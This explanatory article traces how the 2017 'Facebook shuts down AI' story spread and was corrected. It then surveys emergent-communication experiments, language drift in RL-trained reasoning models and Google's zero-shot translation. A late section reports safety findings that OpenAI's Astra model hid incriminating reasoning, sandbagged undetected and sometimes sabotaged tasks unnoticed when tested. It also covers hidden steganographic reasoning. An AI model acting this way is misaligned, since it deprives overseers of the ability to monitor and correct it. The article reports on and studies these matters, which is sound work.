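Most Indian news outlets got the story by a different route, which Sneha (2017) traced in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. The outlets took it from the wire agency IANS, which cited a 30 July report in Tech Times, an American technology site. Tech Times linked to a 29 July article on Inquisitr, another news site, which had used the Bob and Alice exchange from Fast Company. The Indian outlets were therefore fifth in the chain, and only Fast Company, the first, had spoken to anyone at Facebook.

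Inquisitr's contribution, by Sneha's account, was the comparison with *Terminator*. It used the garbled exchange selectively and wove the Skynet scenario around it.

The next change appears in an article in The Santiago Times, an English-language paper in Chile. The article contains the sentences that the agency later quoted from Tech Times, so the two texts must be the same or nearly the same. It says that Facebook "had to pull the plug" on the system "because things got out of hand". It still mentions the change of training, but places it after a shutdown, saying that the researchers shut the systems down and then forced them to speak English. It also mentions that Facebook had built the agents to negotiate with humans, but doesn't connect this to the decision.

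The researcher's worry from Fast Company, that people cannot see how complex AIs reach their results, also appears in The Santiago Times in altered form. There, the AIs have "hidden thought processes", and an unknown language would make "the secrecy of AI agents" even worse. This wording presents a limit on human understanding as concealment by the machines.

The Indian site FactorDaily carries the agency's version, in an article that cites Tech Times and matches Sneha's description of the IANS report. Its first sentence adds that the chatbots were "defying the codes provided", but no code told them to use English. The idea probably comes from the phrase "scripted norms" in The Next Web, because the agency text repeats that sentence from June almost word for word, including the claim that the bots created an entirely new language without human input. The agency text leaves out "well, kinda"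 and "mostly gibberish", as well as the transcript, the only evidence that would have let readers judge for themselves.

The agency text instead brought in Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and it gave a false chronology. It claimed that the incident "took place just days after" the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, but Facebook had published its account of the drift 40 days before Zuckerberg's remarks. The claim also contradicts the text's own statement, a few paragraphs earlier, that the discovery was made in June. Whoever wrote it seems to have mistaken the date of the Tech Times report for the date of the event. In the United States, *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, Tracy's article for the Daily Dot, also cites Tech Times and makes the same mistake, putting Zuckerberg in a *Terminator* situation days after he scolded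 the pessimists.

A repeated word helps show which transcript later articles copied. Bob's first message has one "can" in The Atlantic's transcript but two in the passage that Snopes and BOOM quote from Fast Company: "I can can I I everything else." The doubled word also appears in The Santiago Times and in Scroll.in's *Facebook shuts down AI systems after bots communicate in a language*, which cited Tech Times directly. The marker is imperfect, because Digital Journal credits Fast Company and has only one "can". But writers who included the second "can" were almost certainly not working from The Atlantic's transcript.

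Two sections of The Hindu made opposite decisions about the news agency's story. Metroplus printed it on 1 August, partly because Musk and Zuckerberg were in the news. The main section's editors looked for the primary source and the experts, found that the agency was reporting on somebody else's report, and rejected the story, a decision that required no knowledge of machine learning. The paper's readers' editor, who described the episode in a column, says that corrections from technology reporters proved the main section's editors right within 12 hours.

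### The headlines of 31 July and 1 August

On 31 July the story reached large outlets in Britain and the United States. TechSpective's *Facebook AI Creates Its Own Language In Creepy Preview* (2017), which has the same title as an article that BOOM attributes to Forbes, said the chatbots had "deviated from the script". The International Business Times asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. BroBible's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Inventing Its Own Language* used the phrase about things getting out of hand, described a language that "defied the original code", and said that computers seemed to be becoming self-aware.

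The British papers followed on Tuesday, 1 August. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* names the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". A tabloid quoted a robotics professor as saying that similar technology could be lethal in military robots. That may be true of many kinds of software, but it has no bearing on the experiment.

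Outlets also misreported where quotations came from. Dazed reported that Batra had made his remark about codewords to the Independent, but he had made it to Fast Company more than two weeks earlier. A reader who compared several outlets would have seen Batra apparently saying the same thing to different journalists, and might have taken that as confirmation.

### What the reports had right

It was correct to report in August 2017 that Facebook had ended some runs in which its bots no longer wrote normal English. Lewis told Snopes that in some experiments the bots were not using English as people do, "so we stopped those experiments". The text was also hard for people to read. Lewis granted that "in some sense, they had a simple language" that they could use with each other.

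The phrase "shut down" is misleading, although not exactly false. Researchers end training runs whenever the results are no use to them. When BOOM asked Wilson, he said his understanding was that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, and that whether this involved briefly shutting the system down was "a point where literalism is difficult". He had a point, but the headlines went beyond the literal meaning and suggested that frightened people had to switch off a working system.

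That picture was wrong in three ways. The bots existed only in research and were never part of a Facebook product. The project continued after the drifting runs had ended. And the researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. They said so in August, when they had good reason to calm the public, but they had already given the same account in the paper and blog post in June, before anyone accused them of panicking. The laboratory also released the bots' code, which it would probably not have done if it had been afraid of them.

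### The corrections, and what they got wrong

On 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. In the text reproduced by Netimperative, he wrote that agents trying to solve a task often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward. He added that changing the parameters of an experiment was not the same as "shutting down AI"; if it were, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a machine. According to Sneha, he also pointed out that research on agents inventing their own language was an established subfield. Georgia Tech, his university, recommended the post to readers in *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

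Lewis's statement to Snopes has the same two sentences about parameters and jobs, with "stop" in place of "kill". The two researchers evidently shared a text, so they should not count as independent sources on that point. Lewis added that the odd usage appeared after thousands of conversations, in early experiments that rewarded the bots only for reaching their goal. Later, he said, the team used established techniques "to reward them for using English correctly". This is imprecise, because the paper describes extra training on human examples and no such reward. When Snopes asked whether it was dangerous to let AI systems develop their own languages, Lewis said no, since such systems always pursue goals that people gave them, though a bargaining game is weak evidence for so general a claim.

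The journalists who corrected the story relied heavily on each other. Gizmodo was among the quickest, publishing *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) on the day of Batra's post. The article got the main point right and compared the coverage to a game of telephone, but its source was Fast Company, and it repeated that magazine's errors about a generative adversarial network and a mistake by the programmers. McKay also wrote that the conversation was understandable once someone explained the bots' shorthand, but nobody had explained it, since Batra's remark about codewords was only an illustration.

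The BBC published its correction on 1 August, and Citi 97.3 FM, a radio station in Ghana, reprinted it as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017). The article rejected the idea that the bots were trying to elude their human masters and correctly said that Facebook ended the runs because the bots were doing something the team had no interest in studying. But it claimed that the bots "were programmed to experiment with language" so that researchers could see how this affected the bots' dominance in the discussion. The paper contains no such experiment, and the drift in the bots' language was a side effect.

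The reprint also states as fact that the networks modified English "for the purposes of more efficient interaction". The Drum quotes a more careful wording from the BBC article, in which the networks were only trying to make their interactions more successful, and "whether their approach worked or not was another matter". The BBC must have published both versions at some point. The more careful one fits the evidence better, although even "trying" assumes that the networks' odd wording had a purpose.

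The Independent corrected its article in place. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* on the robotics site Robohub, recorded the article's opening on 31 July, which said Facebook had "shut down two artificial intelligences". The amended version, The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), says Facebook "abandoned an experiment", and a note at the end explains that the programs were not doing the work required and that nobody was afraid of the results. The headline did not change, so the many people who see only the headline would have missed the correction.

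The BBC and the Independent both supported their calmer accounts by claiming that Google's translation software had done something similar. This comparison confuses a network's internal representation with a change in its wording. While withdrawing one story about a company deciding what happened to a machine language, the Independent told another, writing that Google's system had created its own language and that the company "was happy with that development and allowed it to continue".

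Other corrections went too far the other way. Vice said the gibberish "wasn't a secret robot code, but just an error in the programmers' code". The Register wrote that the bots were hardly speaking in a language, that no AI had been shut down, and that Facebook had found and fixed "a software bug". The "mistake in programming" that Wilson described was an omission in the reward, but Vice and The Register presented it as a defect in the software, which would fully explain the strange text.

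Nobody knew enough to say that. Vice was right about the secrecy, but the researchers, who knew the bots best, thought the odd wording carried information. A cautious reporter could have written that the bots may have had a simple code and that no one had published a test of it. A few lines before it mentions the bug, The Register describes the bots as "exchanging bits of information with one another", which would mean they had a code, however poor.

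Unlike most of the coverage, The Register quoted researchers from outside Facebook. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student and an intern at OpenAI, said that agents with a narrow task often end up with something like Morse code, "very simple and never language-like". Two years later he was the lead author of the study that separated positive signaling from positive listening. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, called the bots no more sentient than a bowl of noodles. He also partly blamed large corporate laboratories, which in his view promote their results in the form of journalism without its scepticism. Facebook's blog is a fair example. It supplied the phrase about the bots' own language and claimed that they could "think intelligently about what to say". The bot behind that claim failed to reach a deal in more than 40% of its negotiations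 with people.

In India, The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) addressed the viral headlines on 2 August, and BOOM published its reconstruction the next day. The reconstruction is the most useful of the corrections because BOOM asked where each outlet had got its information, but it contains slips, such as calling Lewis "Mark" and describing OpenAI as part of Tesla. The readers' editor of The Hindu, in a column about verification, wrote that McKay had spoken to the researchers and drew conclusions from "his interviews", but McKay had quoted Fast Company and said so. The column also repeated the BBC's claim that Facebook had programmed the bots to experiment with language.

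### The version that lasted

The story has kept coming back, but the correction has clearly replaced the claim that Facebook panicked. In February 2026, when posts by AI agents on the social network Moltbook set off new headlines about secret languages, Kahn reminded Fortune readers what had happened in 2017. He quoted the Telegraph's "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" and explained that Facebook had only adjusted the experiment.

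Kahn also repeated the efficiency claim, writing that the bots' shorthand "actually conveyed meaning efficiently" and that they had adopted it as the most efficient way to negotiate. His translation of Bob's message about the three items is, apart from a comma, the English phrase that a Digital Journal writer had offered as a comparison in July 2017. Kahn probably took the phrase from there, directly or through another source, but he presented it as what the bot meant.

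Batra told Kahn that the Moltbook agents' models had no doubt been trained on coverage of his experiment, so the agents' talk of private channels was partly "an echo of an echo of an echo".

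## Laboratory studies of codes that agents invent and of text that drifts in training

Laboratory experiments show that agents commonly invent codes, which supports Batra's claim that the Facebook bots' doing so was nothing new. They also show that invented codes can be far less efficient than English, whereas the press claimed that the bots had found something more efficient.

Researchers in the field of emergent communication study agents that learn a code because their task requires them to share information. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) cites work on the subject from as early as 1997, and the 2024 survey *Emergent Language* has more than 120 references. Newer studies include *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), in which the agents forage together.

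### How a code can start from random signals

Many of these experiments use a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees something that a receiver cannot, and sends a signal that has no meaning at the start. The receiver responds, and both score if the response fits what the sender saw.

Ana and Ben can play this game through their wall, this time without agreeing on anything beforehand. Ana draws a red or black card and knocks once or twice, and Ben guesses the colour. Ana has one bag for red cards and one for black, each holding a ball marked "one knock" and a ball marked "two knocks". She draws a ball from the bag that matches her card, knocks that many times and puts the ball back. Ben has one bag for one knock and another for two, each holding a "red" ball and a "black" ball, and he chooses his guess in the same way. After every correct guess,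 both add another ball of the kind they just drew to the bag it came from.

At first Ben is right half the time. Suppose the first card is red, Ana happens to knock once, and Ben happens to guess red. Ana's red bag now holds two "one knock" balls and one "two knocks" ball, and Ben's one-knock bag holds two "red" balls and one "black" ball. The next time Ana has a red card, Ben's chance of guessing right is 2/3 × 2/3 (she knocks once and he guesses red) plus 1/3 × 1/2 (she knocks twice and he guesses red), or about 61%. For a black card, one knock now works only a third of the time, while two knocks still work half the time, so "two knocks" balls will tend to build up in Ana's black bag.

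After many rounds Ana and Ben will probably have a reliable code that neither planned. If their first lucky round had involved two knocks, they would more likely have ended up with the opposite code, which works just as well. Training a pair of neural networks follows the same principle, but it adjusts weights instead of adding balls.

### When messages have parts

In March 2017, three months before the Facebook work appeared, Mordatch and Abbeel described a more ambitious version of the game in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*. Their agents moved around a simulated flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal that specified an agent, an action (go somewhere, look somewhere or do nothing) and a landmark. For example, a different agent might be the only one that knew the blue agent should go to the red landmark. All the agents shared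 the reward. At each step an agent could emit one of 20 abstract symbols or stay silent. It could not send coordinates, because each agent saw the world from its own randomly rotated viewpoint.

The trained agents had separate symbols for actions and for landmark colours, and groups of three also had symbols for each other. A typical message was a symbol the researchers labelled GOTO, followed by one they labelled GREEN. GOTO usually came first because the receiver could start moving before it received the destination. On test runs, the agents scored −0.392 with symbols and −0.920 without them (closer to zero is better). Without symbols, the best they could do was head for the middle of all the landmarks.

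This code works, and its messages are made of parts, but it is very limited. When two agents told a third to go to different landmarks, the third acted on the average of the two instructions, and the agents had developed no symbol for asking which one to follow.

Mordatch and Abbeel had also designed the training to encourage a small, reusable vocabulary. They penalised the agents for every symbol and rewarded them for predicting each other's goals. They also favoured symbols that were already popular by adding to the reward roughly the logarithm of a symbol's share of all use so far. A symbol with a 60% share added about −0.5, and one with a 1% share added about −4.6.

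*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed how much such conditions matter. Batra co-wrote the paper, which came out in the same month as the Facebook work. In its game, A-bot sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. Q-bot cannot see the object but has to report two of its attributes, for instance colour and shape. In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends one symbol and A-bot answers with one. Q-bot then gives its report.

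When each bot had 64 symbols, the bots got every training object right. But A-bot mostly ignored the questions and sent two symbols that together identified the whole object, much like Ana's 25 separate signals for 25 cards. There were 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs, enough for several to mean the same object. The symbols 14 and 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 and 1. For objects that were not in training, the bots reported both attributes correctly only 25.6% of the time.

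Kottur and colleagues then gave Q-bot three symbols, one for each attribute, and A-bot twelve, one for each colour, shape and style. That vocabulary is ideal for building messages from parts, but the bots still did not use it that way, and A-bot's second symbol had no meaning apart from its first. The bots built messages from parts only when the researchers limited A-bot to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. A-bot then could not tell whether a question was the first or the second, so a 1 in answer to the colour question had to mean blue every time. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%. The test was small, with about 13 unseen objects and six possible tasks for each, or 78 cases in all. The earlier score corresponds to 20 correct reports and the later one to 58.

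Researchers can also get messages built from parts by having new networks learn the code from earlier ones, as Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) did in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*. Codes built from parts are quicker to learn, which gives them an advantage each time a new network takes over. These codes also worked better on examples that the researchers had held back from training.

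Batra was right, then, that it is neither alarming nor unusual for agents to develop a code. A code is the expected result when two networks score points by sharing information and have a channel for it. Researchers usually have to apply further pressure before the code has even the simple structure of Ana's two groups of knocks.

### Are invented codes more efficient?

The claim that machines drop English for efficiency sounds plausible, because people shorten expressions they use often. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf found that the more frequent a word is, the shorter it tends to be, and researchers have observed this in every human language they have studied. If the claim is right, codes that machines design from scratch should be at least as efficient as human languages.

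Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested this at Facebook's AI laboratory in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019). A network called Speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and wrote a message, and a second network, called Listener, had to identify the input from that message. The most common input came up 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. In the version closest to human writing, Speaker had 40 symbols, including one that ended the message, and could use up to 30 per message.

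An ideal code would need at most three symbols for any input, counting the end marker. One possible message has length 1, 39 have length 2 and 1,521 have length 3, which is more than enough for 1,000 inputs. If the most common inputs got the shortest messages, the average length would be 2.29.

The table gives the average lengths, weighted by how often each input or word comes up.

| Code | Average length |
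|---|---|
| Ideal code | 2.29 |
| The 1,000 most common English words | 3.68 |
| Networks' code, with a charge for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks' code, with no charge for length | 29.40 |

With no pressure to keep messages short, the networks used nearly the maximum length for every input, and the most common inputs got the longest messages. The code worked, since the researchers counted only runs in which Listener was right more than 99% of the time, but its messages were longer than random typing would have produced.

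Chaabouni and colleagues traced the length of the messages to Listener. Before any training, Speaker showed no bias toward long messages, but Listener's internal representations were further apart for the long messages than for the other codes, which made the long messages easier to tell apart. Extra symbols carried no penalty, so nothing offset this advantage. When the researchers penalized Speaker for each symbol, common inputs got shorter messages, as in human languages. Training then succeeded less often, and with a large enough penalty it failed altogether.

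The long code could still be called efficient because it made Listener's job easier, but the 2017 articles described a shorthand that saved time. These networks were small and had never seen English, so the experiment cannot show what Bob and Alice's text meant. It does remove the general reason for assuming that the text must have been a shorthand. Facebook's reward formula had no penalty for length either, and Chaabouni and colleagues also found a strong tendency to repeat the same symbol.

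Researchers have deliberately made modern language models write more briefly. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes two recent examples. To save space in the models' input, Zhu and colleagues prompted models to compress text into a form that people cannot read but models can still use. Vaduguru and colleagues trained models to form conventions with a partner during a conversation so that they could communicate more efficiently with people.

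### Measuring how far English drifts

Unlike the agents that invented these codes, the agents that Lee and colleagues studied started with a human language, and their task allowed the researchers to measure how that language changed. Agent A translates a French sentence into English, and Agent B translates A's English into German. Both agents begin as ordinary translation systems. In the joint training, A's reward is the log probability that B gives to the correct German sentence, so the intermediate English matters only for conveying the message to B. B learns, by supervised learning, to produce the correct German from whatever A sends.

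The sentences were picture captions that existed in all three languages, so the researchers could compare A's messages with real English translations. They scored the messages with BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Training | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only B learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
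| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with added reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with added rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both agents learned and only the quality of the German counted in training, the German score rose by about 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. But when B learned alone and A's English stayed the same, the German score still rose by 6 points, so the drift accounted for at most about 2 points of the gain.

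A's messages had become repetitive. For a French caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. Lee and colleagues had to limit the length of the messages because training did not reward A for stopping, and A tended to repeat the same token.

Some of the drift did carry information. One trained pair used "punk" for "child". In 35 captions whose English version contained "child", A wrote "punk" 15 times, although nothing in its training data connected the two words. In one example A wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and B correctly produced the German for "a child sits on a rock". The word had acquired a new meaning for these two agents, as Batra suggested might have happened with "the". The doubled words in the same message have no obvious function.

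Lee and colleagues tried to fix this by adding two terms to A's reward. The first came from a separate language model and was higher for fluent English. But a fluent sentence may have nothing to do with the original, as in their example of a message about two elephants and a lion that turns into a remark about democracy. The second term was therefore higher if another network could match the message to the picture that went with the caption.

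With both terms, the English recovered most of its score. When the researchers trained the fluency model on picture captions instead of Wikipedia text, the English reached 26.24, almost the original level. The German was also more than 3 points better than when A was free to drift. The terms added information, so this result does not prove that English is the best possible code for the task. But if the agents had drifted because English limited their performance, pulling them back towards it should have lowered their score.

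### The same gap in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they give their answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning that scores only the answer, so the wording of the chain of thought is not scored directly. The wording of the Facebook bots' messages was not scored directly either, because their points depended only on the deal.

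*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought became hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

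The training formula shows why nothing prevented this. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.7 for a correct attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, whether it is English, Chinese or a meaningless fragment.

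The full formula also had a small KL penalty, the kind of term that kept Wang and colleagues' bargaining bots close to their starting version. But DeepSeek replaced the comparison version with the latest one every 400 steps, so it changed along with the model.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek started training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the intended language. DeepSeek reports that the reward slightly reduced performance. In its test on a smaller model, mathematics results stayed about the same and coding results became slightly worse.

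Mixed Chinese and English is very different from an invented language. Sullivan and Koller doubt whether it even counts as drift, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation. In January 2025, TechCrunch had reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which sometimes switched to Chinese after a question in English. Outside experts offered conflicting explanations, including the influence of Chinese data-labelling companies. ChatGPT showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the cause.

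In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published reasoning in which the model o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in unusual ways. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that the evaluation organisation METR uncovered. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a clear note about the final steps of the code.

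A milder form appears in the finished text that ordinary users read. Users have nicknamed the style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish", and someone has built a translator for it. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means the same as the shorter "Only owners can merge".

### Does reasoning have to become unreadable?

Sullivan and Koller claim to have proved that developers cannot limit drift without also limiting performance. The RLVR in their title stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, which means reward from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct. They define a model's drift as

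drift = average over prompts of Σ *P*(text) × log(*P*(text) / π(text))

where *P* is the probability that people would produce a given chain of thought and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. This is the model's extra loss when it predicts human text, compared with a perfect model of that text.

One of their theorems confirms what the Facebook and DeepSeek formulas suggest. If the reward depends only on the answer, the chain of thought can drift arbitrarily far while the reward rises or stays level. Supervised learning limits this drift because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples. The theorem doesn't predict how far a real model will drift.

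The theorem about performance is less convincing as a claim about readability. To get the highest possible reward, the model must put all its probability on the best answer, but people's answers always vary. Suppose people give the right answer 90% of the time and a particular wrong one 10% of the time, and a model's chains of thought are exactly like theirs. If the model gives the right answer 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 99.9999%, the drift is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. The drift grows only because the model has become more reliable, while its reasoning is as easy to read as before.

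Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that human-like reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems that defeat people, so a model that wrote such reasoning and still answered correctly would have to be using the words in a different sense. But reasoning that is rare among people can still be readable. A new proof, for example, may use only ordinary mathematical English. Sullivan and Koller also write that they have not established how much drift a practical level of performance requires, which is the question that matters most to developers.

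They report that in their experiments, drift appeared mainly when a model had to learn behaviour that its original version could not produce. If that holds for the largest models, the hardest problems will be the most likely to produce strange reasoning.

### Shorthand, leftovers or hidden content

Strange passages in a chain of thought could be a useful shorthand that helps the model reach its answer. They could also be habits that training reinforced because they happened to occur in successful attempts, or they could conceal something from human readers. The same passage can look consistent with all three explanations, even though their implications are very different.

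The best evidence for shorthand comes from a 2025 study by Jose. By Sullivan and Koller's account, Jose removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning and found that performance fell considerably. This suggests that those passages helped the models. However, removing text also puts a model in a situation it did not meet in training, so it may do worse even if the missing text carried no information. A stronger test would replace each passage with filler of the same length, and separately with a plain English paraphrase. If the paraphrase worked as well as the original and the filler did not, the passage would have carried information that could also be written in plain English.

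DeepSeek's language-consistency test is a rough version of that comparison, because it made a model keep to one language. Sullivan and Koller cite the model's lower performance as support for their theorem, but the loss was slight, so if mixing languages was a shorthand, it does not seem to have helped the model much.

The choice of language can still affect results. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) includes tests of a model trained on R1's outputs, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. On the easiest puzzles, the model was right 95% of the time when the question was in English, 81% in French, 59% in Japanese and 45% in Arabic. A model could therefore become more accurate by switching to a language it handles better. However, these tests varied the language of the question, so they do not isolate the effect of the language in which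 the model reasons.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes a pattern that fits the leftover explanation. As reinforcement learning went on, models' reasoning reverted to the language that had dominated their original training data, rather than developing into a new code, and performance in languages with little data got much worse.

Sullivan and Koller also found that separate training runs with the same starting model and the same problems developed different quirks. This does not show whether the quirks were accidents or a useful shorthand, because one would expect either to differ between runs. Ana and Ben, for example, could have settled on either of two codes depending on their first lucky round.

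Studies are also difficult to compare because, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some have an AI model judge whether a person could follow the reasoning, while others ask people to check it. A specialist may understand a passage that a casual reader can't, and an AI judge may be able to follow text that no person could.

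Of the explanations for strange text, hidden content worries people most and has the least evidence behind it. A model that concealed its reasoning well would write ordinary text, because strange text attracts attention. OpenAI looked for this in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning, meaning reasoning concealed in ordinary and seemingly unrelated text. This does not prove that the model has no secret code, but it is evidence against one.

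In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall.

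A chain of thought can be readable and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the important part. OpenAI mostly describes omission, which requires no code, so a translator for strange vocabulary would not help.

### How the press covered unreadable reasoning

Coverage of Astra stayed closer to the evidence than the Facebook coverage had. Neither The Stack nor Gizmodo claimed in its headline that the model had invented a language. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the company's finding of a "substantial decrease", but it also displayed above the headline the phrase "unchecked alien intelligence", from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

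Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, had brought that idea back into the news in 2025. He said on the podcast One Decision that he would not be surprised if AI systems developed their own language for thinking, which people could not follow. He was speculating and reported no new experiment.

A more specific worry in September 2026 concerned reports that Astra used a "looped" architecture, in which a model passes its internal representations through the same layers several times before it chooses a token (Fortune, 2026). More of the computation then happens in those representations and less in text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, since the design did not necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting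 group AI Futures Project, warned Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". If they did, people could lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning even though the text it wrote remained ordinary English.

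## Looking inside a network: Google's translation system and the interlingua claim

In the earliest of the four episodes, Google researchers trained a network that could translate between languages it had never seen paired, and they examined its internal representations to find out how. The concern about looped models is also about internal representations, but nobody at Google found the translation network's alarming.

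### One network for many languages

In late 2016 Google Translate supported 103 languages, which makes 103 × 102 = 10,506 possible directions of translation. A separate network for each direction would have been too expensive, and even translating only to and from English would have taken more than 200 networks. To reduce costs, Johnson and colleagues trained one network on several language pairs at once.

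They kept the design that Google already used for single pairs. An encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the translation one word piece at a time. Between them, a component called attention calculates how much each part of the source sentence should count towards the next word piece. If the encoder has produced three lists, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and attention gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the decoder receives

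*c* = 0.7 *h*₁ + 0.2 *h*₂ + 0.1 *h*₃

This mixture is called a context vector, and the network computes a new one for every word piece it writes.

All the languages shared the same encoder, attention, decoder and vocabulary of word pieces. The only addition was a token at the start of the source sentence that named the target language. To teach the network to translate "Hello, how are you?" into Spanish, the researchers put a token meaning "to Spanish" before the English words. They did not specify the source language, which can make a word ambiguous. In the blog post *Google's new NMT speaks its own language*, Mosca, then a PhD student at Birkbeck, University of London, gives the example of "burro", which means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. The rest of the sentence usually makes clear which is meant.

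Sharing one network among language pairs reduced translation quality somewhat. A network with 255 million weights, the size Google used for a single pair, handled 12 pairs with an average drop of 5.6% in translation scores. With 650 million weights, the drop was 2.5%. The 12 separate networks it could replace had 3 billion weights in total, so this was a good tradeoff for Google.

### Japanese to Korean without examples

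Suppose the training data pairs Japanese with English and Korean with English, in both directions, but doesn't pair Japanese with Korean. The encoder still learns to process Japanese from the Japanese-to-English examples, and the decoder learns to write Korean from the English-to-Korean examples. A user can now put the token for "to Korean" in front of a Japanese sentence.

The training does not guarantee a sensible result. The decoder has written Korean only from context vectors that came from English sentences. It can translate a Japanese sentence into Korean to the extent that the sentence's vectors resemble those for an English sentence with the same meaning. In *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, the blog post that announced the work on 22 November, Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) reported "reasonable" translations between Japanese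 and Korean in both directions. This is called zero-shot translation, and the network did it without writing an English sentence along the way, although it had learned both languages through English.

Reporters concentrated on this case, but the scores in the paper are for other pairs of languages. They use BLEU, the score that Lee and colleagues used to measure drift, which combines four kinds of overlap with a human translation:

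BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the machine's translation that also occur in the human one, *p*₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. *B* lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short, and is otherwise 1.

Suppose the human translation is "the train to Lisbon leaves at nine in the morning" and the machine writes "departs" instead of "leaves". Nine of the ten words match, along with 7 of the 9 two-word sequences, 5 of the 8 three-word sequences and 3 of the 7 four-word sequences. The score is about 66 out of 100, so one harmless synonym has lowered it by a third. A useful system can therefore score 30 over a whole set of test sentences. Comparing systems on the same sentences is more informative than looking at a single system's score.

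For Portuguese to Spanish, Johnson and colleagues report these scores:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system, going through English | 28.99 |
| Neural networks, going through English | 30.91 |
| Neural network trained directly on all available Portuguese–Spanish examples | 31.50 |
| Zero-shot, trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
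| Network trained in both directions, plus a small set of direct examples | 31.77 |

The researchers had expected zero-shot translation not to work at all, so a score of 24.75 was striking. But it was still about 6 points lower than the score for translating into English and then into Spanish. The gap was wider for Spanish to Japanese, where zero-shot translation scored 9.14 and translating through English scored 18.00. Whatever the network used in place of English worked less well as an intermediate step. Zero-shot translation took half as long, though, because it translated once instead of twice.

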